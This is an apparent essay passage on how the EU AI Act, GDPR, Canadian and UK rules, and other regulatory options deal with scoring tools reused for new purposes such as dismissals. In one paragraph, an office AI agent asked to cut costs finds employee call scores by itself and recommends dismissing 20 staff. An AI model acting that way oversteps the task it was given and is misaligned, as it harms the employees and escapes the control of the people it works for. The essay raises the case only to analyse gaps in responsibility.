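Suppose a vendor sells a broadband company a tool that reads transcripts of customer calls and scores each one from 0 to 100 on how well the customer's problem was solved. According to the instructions, the scores are for product statistics, such as finding which router causes the most trouble. Each record includes the ID of the employee who took the call. A year later, the company has to cut 20 of its 200 support jobs. A manager sorts the scores by employee, and the company dismisses the 20 people with the lowest averages.

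The tool was not high-risk when the company bought it, because product statistics are not on the list in Annex III. The list does include evaluating employees' performance and decisions to end someone's employment.

The scores may also be too imprecise for the new use. Suppose the scores of individual calls have a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 10,000 calls about one router has a standard error of 0.2 points, while an average over one employee's 100 calls has a standard error of 2. If employees' true averages also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half the variation in the manager's ranking is due to chance. About half of the 20 people dismissed would not be among the 20 weakest. Employees who mostly handle calls about the worst router would also score lower through no fault of their own.

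### Foreseeable misuse

A vendor that stores employee IDs next to scores could easily guess that a customer might use them to rank its staff. This would be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

A tool is not high-risk merely because its misuse is foreseeable. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, state that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse only if their system is already high-risk. The vendor of the call tool has no such duty because the tool's stated purpose is harmless, even though the harm from misuse is easy to predict.

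### Vague and contradictory purpose statements

Under the draft guidelines, a provider that describes its tool vaguely to avoid the high-risk rules would make them more likely to apply. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability therefore matters, but only when the provider's description leaves room for the use.

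A disclaimer would not help a vendor whose marketing contradicts it. Suppose the call tool's terms of service forbid using it to evaluate staff, but the brochure promises "insights into your products and your teams" and shows a league table of employees. The tool would count as high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the vendor would have to meet the provider's duties.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to overcome. Many makers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment or public-sector decisions, so a line in their terms of service may not be enough to exclude those uses.

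Article 3(12) firmly supports the rule on contradictory statements, because it expressly includes sales materials. Treating silence as an intention is harder to justify, because the definition refers to uses the provider has specified. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### What Article 6(3) exempts

Some systems with a use on the list are still not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs one of four kinds of minor task, on the reasoning that it doesn't materially influence the decision. This is how the exemptions might apply to other software at the broadband company:

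| Exempt task | Could qualify | Would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end | Suggesting which contracts to renew |
| Improving finished human work | Tidying the wording of a supervisor's appraisal | Changing the appraisal's conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing that appraisals across the company have become harsher, for a person to look into | Replacing the marks that supervisors gave |
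| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the company's rules on redundancy | Scoring the employees who might lose their jobs |

A score or a ranking will rarely qualify as a preparatory task. According to the European Commission, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role in it, so its task isn't merely preparatory. The broadband company could not claim that its ranking only helped prepare a manager's decision.

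The exemptions also never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. Ranking employees by their call scores is profiling. The European Commission gives the less obvious example of a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns. The tool would normally qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but it loses that exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

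Human approval of a tool's output doesn't change the tool's classification either. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't exempt a system from the category. The draft guidelines also count a tool as making employment decisions if a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the tool's output. This resembles the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA, although the guidelines apply it to what the provider intends, not to what the manager does.

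Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

An exemption can also depend on how people later use a tool's results. In another of the European Commission's examples, a public agency uses software to check its past benefits decisions for inconsistencies. The software can be exempt if the agency uses it for quality checks and not to evaluate individual staff, for instance in annual appraisals. But the records that reveal inconsistent decisions may also show who made them, and a manager might well consult them when preparing an appraisal.

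### When a deployer becomes the provider

The Act addresses this kind of change mainly in Article 25. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and the system becomes high-risk as a result. This includes systems previously exempt under Article 6(3).

If the broadband company becomes the provider, it takes on the duties the vendor would have had if it had sold the tool for choosing dismissals. Before using the ranking, the company would have to assess its risks, test its accuracy for this purpose, write technical documentation and arrange human oversight. It would also have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But providers of employment tools normally carry out this assessment themselves, so outsiders might not notice that half of the ranking is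 chance.

The company might also lack the information it needs, since only the vendor knows how the tool scores a call. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, to disclose known limitations and failures, and to allow targeted access for testing. It also introduced fines for providers that don't cooperate.

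However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful vendor would therefore exclude such uses, to keep its tool out of the high-risk category and avoid having to help customers who ignore the exclusion. This is fair to the vendor, which never offered the tool for dismissals. A company that needs the vendor's help to complete its assessment cannot lawfully use the ranking without it, so the exclusion can effectively ban this use. But if the company goes ahead anyway, its employees may find that nobody has the documents showing how the tool works.

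### New use without a technical change

Nobody in the call centre changed the software, and the manager only sorted a table, but Article 25(1)(c) doesn't mention technical changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants. Schnurr writes that the legal trigger is the change of purpose, not a technical change to the chatbot.

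That company did build something, however, with its own instructions to the chatbot and an automatic shortlist. Schnurr finds it less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant and some people in the HR department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If every such use counted, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr thinks this could conflict with the Act's aim of keeping duties in proportion to risk. (The think tank that published the paper, CERRE, had support or input from several corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, though it says they bear no responsibility for the content.)

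The broadband company could also argue that it did not modify the intended purpose, because the provider defines that purpose and a customer cannot change it by sorting a table. The dismissals would then be misuse. But on that reading a deployer could hardly ever become a provider through Article 25(1)(c), even though Article 25 explicitly names deployers. It makes more sense to say that a company sets a new purpose for its own copy of a system when it adopts a new use.

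The company might also argue that the manager only reused old results and never ran the AI system for the new purpose. The draft guidelines weaken this argument because their test is whether the decision maker relies significantly on the system's output. It would be odd if a company could avoid the rules by exporting the scores to a spreadsheet first.

The company's behavior is probably the best evidence of a new purpose. If it chooses 20 people for dismissal entirely by their scores, it seems to have adopted a new purpose. If a supervisor looks up one employee's average out of curiosity and the company takes no action, it would be hard to say that the company has become a provider. Many cases fall in between, such as when managers regularly glance at the averages before deciding on promotions.

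### From one high-risk use to another

Suppose instead that the vendor had sold the tool for scoring job applicants on practice calls, which would have made it high-risk from the start. If the company later used it to choose whom to dismiss, Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The company would become the provider under Article 25(1)(b) if it had made a "substantial modification" to the tool.

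Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

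The retailer changed the purpose, the data and the software together. If it had changed only the purpose, Article 3(23) might not have applied, because it requires "a change to an AI system" that results in a modified purpose, and on a strict reading a new use of unchanged software doesn't qualify. A company could then become a provider by using a product-statistics tool for dismissals, but not by using a hiring tool for them. A broader reading would treat a change of purpose as itself a change to the system, which avoids this odd result but fits the wording less well.

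Even on the strict reading, deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the provider's instructions, so the company would breach that duty by using a hiring tool for dismissals. But it might not have to test the tool for its new use.

A change of threshold raises a similar question. In another of Schnurr's variants, an HR department uses the vendor's own settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Whether the tool needs a new assessment depends largely on what the original one covered. A vendor that assesses its tool for a wide range of settings and uses does more work at the start, but its customers have fewer assessments to repeat.

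### Combined systems and agents

A company could also divide a high-risk task among several tools that each look harmless. At the broadband company, one AI agent might transcribe the calls, another score them, a third calculate average scores for each employee, and a fourth draft a list of dismissals. Under the draft guidelines, these agents count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The transcription agent could not then rely on the exemption for procedural tasks, even if it would qualify on its own. Genuinely separable software, such as a calendar that books the dismissal meetings, would not count as part of the system.

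This works when somebody has set up the agents to choose dismissals. But suppose a manager asks a general office agent for a plan to cut support costs by 10%. The agent finds the call scores by itself, ranks the staff and recommends dismissing 20 of them. Nobody gave it that purpose. Schnurr argues that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and that it is unclear who would be responsible. If the manager then dismisses those 20 people, the company has arguably adopted the purpose, but by then the ranking already exists and nobody has assessed it.

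Linked tools can also affect one another even when their purposes stay the same. In Schnurr's hospital example, one tool rates patients' risk before surgery, and a separate alarm on the ward uses this rating to set its threshold. A routine update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may then work less well because its maker validated it with the old ratings. The alarm's performance has changed, but perhaps neither tool has undergone a substantial modification.

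### Delays and missing guidelines

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It blamed delays in setting up national authorities and in writing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to that month's update of *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

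Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules apply to systems that go into service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the broadband company starts ranking its staff in March 2027 and never alters the software, it could argue that it may keep doing so indefinitely without complying.

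If it starts in March 2028, the dismissed employees have a better argument, because the company is then putting a high-risk system into service after the deadline. The company could reply that the software has been in use since 2026 and its design is the same. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which can include a new purpose, but the amending regulation's recitals refer only to changes in design. An exemption that depends on design alone would cover many cases of function creep, since often only the design stays the same.

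The official guidance is also incomplete. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable.

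The draft leaves the details of Article 25 to separate guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these among the planned guidance, along with guidelines on substantial modification. Neither set seems to be public yet, even as a draft, and they are the documents most likely to specify whether sorting a table by employee triggers Article 25.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. If the call tool judged from employees' voices whether they sounded irritated, using it on them would generally be illegal. The ban does not cover a tool that judges from a transcript whether a call solved the problem.

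The Act will also never cover some of the simplest tools, because it applies only to AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt's income averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act.

### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The GDPR applies even to simple arithmetic on data about identifiable people, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits them from further processing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

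Without consent or a law that permits the new use, Article 6(4) requires an organisation to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to people, and what safeguards exist. Most of these factors would count against the broadband company, because finding faulty routers has little to do with choosing whom to dismiss, employees depend on their employer, and they could lose their jobs.

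The GDPR treats further use of data for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. But under one of its recitals, statistical purposes exclude using the results for decisions about a particular person. The company can rely on this rule when it averages its call scores by router, but not once it uses the averages to decide whom to dismiss.

Purpose limitation is therefore the clearest existing rule against what the company did, and breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its main weakness is that it applies to data and not to tools. The company could announce that it will record and score all new calls to evaluate its staff. It could then use the same imprecise tool on the new recordings without breaching purpose limitation, because evaluation would be their stated purpose. Separate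 rules would still require the company to have a legal basis for the processing and to treat its employees fairly.

The company also writes the statement of purpose and is the first to judge whether a new use is compatible with it. A privacy notice that mentions "service quality and staff development" would make the ranking easier to defend, though a regulator might find that wording too vague. Consent is no more reliable here than in credit scoring. Legislators have more freedom, since an EU or national law can authorise an incompatible use if it is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue certain public aims. A European parliament that wanted to use a rehabilitation score to bar people from parole, as Louisiana did, could try to rely on that exception.

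## Ways to regulate a change of use

Since purpose limitation covers data but not tools, lawmakers could also regulate what happens when a score gets a new use. They have six main options:

| Option | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted uses | Lawmakers write the list, deployers check it | Any use that is not on the list | Good new uses wait for an amendment | A vague entry permits almost anything |
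| Ban on a particular reuse | Lawmakers or a regulator | The banned use | Low, if the use does more harm than good | Organisations find a similar use that the wording misses |
| Duty to retest and give notice | The deployer, with the provider's help | A new consequence, group or threshold | Delay and the work of validation | The deployer denies that anything has changed |
| Audit of the score's influence | An independent auditor | The calendar | Staff time, and some decisions made without the score | The auditor checks paperwork instead of decisions |
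| Expiry date | Whoever approved the use | The calendar | Repeated reviews | Officials renew out of habit |
| Separate authority to flag and to decide | Two units or two organisations | Each flag | More staff and slower decisions | The second unit signs whatever it receives |

### Off-label prescribing

Medicine has rules for new uses of an approved product. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use before selling it for that use. Doctors may then prescribe the drug for other conditions, because the FDA does not regulate how they practise. The company generally may not promote those other uses, though it can share some scientific findings about them. Courts have also limited the government's power to punish truthful statements about such uses. In 2004 the drug maker Warner-Lambert agreed to plead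 guilty and pay $430 million for promoting Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for conditions such as bipolar disorder.

Off-label prescribing helps patients who have no approved alternative, including many children and people with rare diseases. But David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of American doctors' prescribing of common drugs was off-label, and that 73% of this had little or no scientific support.

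Doctors get this freedom because they have examined the patient, owe them a duty of care, and can stop the drug if it does harm. The patient can also usually refuse the drug. People who receive a score rarely have any of these protections. They did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. An insurer or a landlord may gain from turning them down, and if the refusal is automatic, no professional considers their case. The closest equivalent to a prescribing doctor is probably a social worker who uses a risk score to offer a family extra help, which the family can decline.

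The limits on promotion are easier to apply to scores. Under a similar rule, Experian could not suggest 620 as a minimum credit score for renting an apartment until it had shown that the score predicts unpaid rent. But the rule would affect only uses that a vendor encourages. Louisiana's legislature made TIGER a bar to parole without a vendor promoting that use.

### Lists and bans

The Fair Credit Reporting Act's list of permitted uses contains strict entries, like the one for child support agencies, and loose ones, like "legitimate business need". Organisations will prefer the loose ones, and they can write their own statements of purpose just as broadly. A good entry therefore has to name the action as well as the aim. For example, "choosing which claimants to phone" would permit only phone calls, while "preventing benefit fraud" would also permit automatic fines.

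A closed list of permitted uses blocks good new uses along with bad ones until someone amends it. That is easier to accept when a use could lead to prison or the loss of an income than when it could lead only to a reminder letter.

Lawmakers can ban one reuse without restricting others, but they usually do so only after people have been harmed. The wording of a ban can also leave a gap. Medicare bars insurers from ending nursing home coverage based only on a predicted length of stay, so an insurer may be able to comply by adding a second reason. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) has the same weakness in its proposed list of unacceptable uses, which includes police action against people "based only on" a predicted probability of crime.

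Bans make the most sense where better evidence would not help, such as when judges use forecasts of reoffending to set sentence lengths.

### Retesting before a new consequence

A duty to retest applies before anyone is harmed, and it lets an organisation go ahead with the new use if the evidence is good. The closest existing example is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It covers tools that federal departments use to make decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, or to assess people for such decisions.

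Before a department starts using a tool, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the tool on one of four levels. At Level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, the tool may decide alone and needs no special approval. At Level III, where the effects are lasting and hard to reverse, the department's top civil servant must approve it. Level IV requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both of these levels, a person must make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that this rule might also cover AI agents.

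Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the responsible official must update a tool's assessment when its "functionality or scope" changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, such changes include using the tool for a new group of clients or a different service, but not routine maintenance. The directive also covers a score that an officer only sees while making a decision, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling the score advisory.

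The change that caused most trouble in the earlier cases was giving a score heavier consequences while the people and the software stayed the same. The guide's examples leave this change out. The examples are not exhaustive, and the general test is whether a modification could affect the decision, so a strict reading would include it. But a department could reply that it had modified its procedure, not the system. It would be safer to require a new assessment whenever a score is newly used to refuse, stop or penalise something, or whenever its threshold changes.

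The directive also doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, or tools that only "automate calculations". A department might have claimed the calculation exclusion for a scheme like Robodebt, even though averaging replaced a judgement about whether somebody owed money. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* describes an internal review's concerns about police tools that guide patrols or help identify suspects without quite making a decision.

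Departments also need to know what standard they must meet. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian MPs that departments had looked for one, but "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A department could use the threshold formula to set a standard, then show that its flags are correct often enough to meet it.

Retesting delays useful tools. One of the child-protection scores discussed earlier cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. In a county with 100 such admissions a year, holding back an equally good tool for three months would lead to about five more admissions. The county could avoid about half of them by using the tool in a random half of cases from the start, which would also test it. Such a trial is much harder to defend for an untested automatic fine, because innocent people would be punished during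 it.

Small deployers may also be unable to afford a proper test. Suppose a town wants to know, to within 3 percentage points, what share of a screening tool's flags are wrong. If the true share is about 10%, the number of flags it has to check is

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

A town with 60 flags a year would need more than six years to gather enough flags, but twenty similar towns could do it together in about four months. The vendor is best placed to organise this because it already deals with all of them. The pooled result could mislead a town whose applicants differ from the rest, so each town should still check a few dozen of its own flags for large errors. A town that can't get even this evidence could use the tool to decide whom to phone and leave refusals to its staff.

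### What public records have achieved

Giving notice is cheaper than retesting, and governments have more experience requiring it. In November 2021 the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use a tool. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The requirement covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

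Departments complied slowly, but the mandate worked better than the voluntary scheme before it. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reported 47 records a year after the announcement, more than half of them only weeks old. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

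It is harder to tell how many tools are still missing. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. But departments search for their own tools, and the claim does not cover the many arm's-length public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows bodies to withhold information whose release might harm law enforcement or help people game a process. Some of that secrecy is justified, but it limits scrutiny of policing and fraud control, where scores can do the most damage.

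Canada's figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that in April 2024 a research database listed hundreds of federal AI projects, while the public register of impact assessments had 18 entries. Departments did not necessarily ignore the directive in hundreds of cases, because many of the projects made no decisions about people, and others predated the rules or belonged to exempt agencies. The government could not settle the question. A Treasury Board official told Global News in 2025 that there was no "full and complete list" of its AI uses.

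In November 2025 Canada launched a wider register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Of the systems listed, 39% were in production and about 21% used personal information. The entries described what the software could do but rarely how staff were trained to interpret its output or when they could depart from it. The paper calls the likely result "visibility without contestability". For example, a reader can learn that a risk score exists but not whether staff use it to make decisions.

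Records could still help with the problem Koops raised, the need for a baseline for comparison. If a record states that a score only selects cases for a phone call, a claimant who receives an automatic fine has evidence that the use has changed. This requires the government to keep every dated version of the record and to include the action attached to the score. Publishing a risk also does not reduce it by itself. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a tool that suggests matches for disability benefit claims, and that the department acknowledged in its risk assessment that staff might simply accept the suggestion.

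### Audits and expiry dates

Some changes of use, such as naviHealth's staff targets and the recruiter who spends ten seconds on each applicant, have no announcement or obvious starting date. An audit of influence can detect these changes by withholding the score at random or planting known errors, but it will usually detect them late. If audits are annual and changes are equally likely at any time of year, the average delay is six months. An office that issues 500 penalties a month would issue about 3,000 in that time.

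Audits can also become a formality, like New York City's checks on employers under its hiring law, which missed most of the potential breaches that state auditors later found. An audit is less likely to become one if a regulator chooses the auditor and the result has a fixed consequence. For example, a department that calls its score advisory might have to declare that the score changes no more than 10 outcomes in 100. If the auditor finds 40, the department would have to meet the rules for a gate. Fining the department for exceeding the limit would be a mistake, because it would encourage staff to ignore a good score.

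Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat proposed in 2024 that departments record human overrides and use them to find problems. This would give auditors useful data if departments also recorded how the overridden cases turned out.

With an expiry date, a use ends unless somebody renews it. Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule, but missing a review does not automatically end a tool's permission. The EU's AI Act is even further from an expiry rule, since it may exempt older systems indefinitely if their design stays the same.

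An agency may come to depend on the tool before the renewal date. Once the staff who used to do the work have left, refusing renewal would stop the service, so officials will renew the tool whatever the evidence shows. The agency can avoid this by handling a small share of cases without the tool throughout the approval period. Officials can also use those cases to compare results with and without the tool when they decide whether to renew it.

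### Separating flags from decisions

Michigan's MiDAS both detected fraud and imposed the penalty, and DOGE both chose humanities grants for cancellation and sent the letters. A law could require different people to do these two jobs. In a benefits office, the fraud unit's software could open a case but would be technically unable to stop a payment. A second unit would have to enter evidence from another source before the payment could stop.

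Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, draws a similar distinction for AI agents. In an advisory review, an action can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection, whereas an effective gate connects the rejection to something that prevents the action. An office can test which one it has by having a reviewer reject a planted case and checking whether the payment continues. Jarmak also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence for another. Retesting a score for each new consequence follows the same principle.

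A second signature alone is not enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers were allowed to change the result but seldom did. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises this example from the EU's data protection supervisor, who says people don't intervene because they fear the consequences or defer to the system, among other reasons. The second unit therefore needs its own evidence, and its managers should not be rewarded for agreeing with the first.

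This option costs the most per case but is often still affordable. In the earlier example, an hour of independent review for each of the 585 flagged claims would take about a third of one employee's working year and could spare up to 495 innocent people a fine.

### The options applied to PATTERN

Attorney General Barr's memo of 26 March 2020 gave priority for pandemic home confinement only to prisoners whom PATTERN rated minimum risk. This case is a hard test for these options because the decision was urgent. The Bureau of Prisons also changed the rating's cut-offs without telling the public.

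| Option | Barr's memo | The unannounced cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of uses | Blocked on 26 March, until Congress added the use | Missed, unless the list also fixed the cut-offs |
| Ban on a particular reuse | Missed, unless lawmakers had already banned scores in release decisions | Missed |
| Duty to retest and give notice | Caught before the memo took effect | Caught before staff used the new chart, if the duty covers thresholds |
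| Annual audit of influence | Caught up to a year later | Caught up to a year later, if auditors compared the charts |
| Expiry after 90 days | Reconsidered on 24 June | Reconsidered then only if the renewal covered cut-offs |
| Separate authority to decide | Caught when an independent reviewer read the first refused file | Caught case by case, if the reviewer could look past the rating |

A closed list would have taken effect at once, but it would also have prevented a sensible use of the rating, which was to help officials choose whose file to read first. A duty to retest could have allowed that use immediately and forbidden refusals based on the rating until the department had published the results of a new test.

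Part of that check would have been quick. On 3 April, eight days after the memo, civil-rights groups used the government's own figures to show what was wrong with the threshold. Gathering evidence on how people behave in home confinement would have taken longer.

A reviewer would have had to be independent of both the Bureau and the Attorney General, to whom the Bureau answers. A federal judge took on a similar role at Elkton prison, but not until 19 May, almost eight weeks after the memo. The duty to give notice would have helped most with the cut-offs. Blayne Davis, who missed the minimum category by one point, would have known which chart applied to him and could have challenged it while the decision still mattered.
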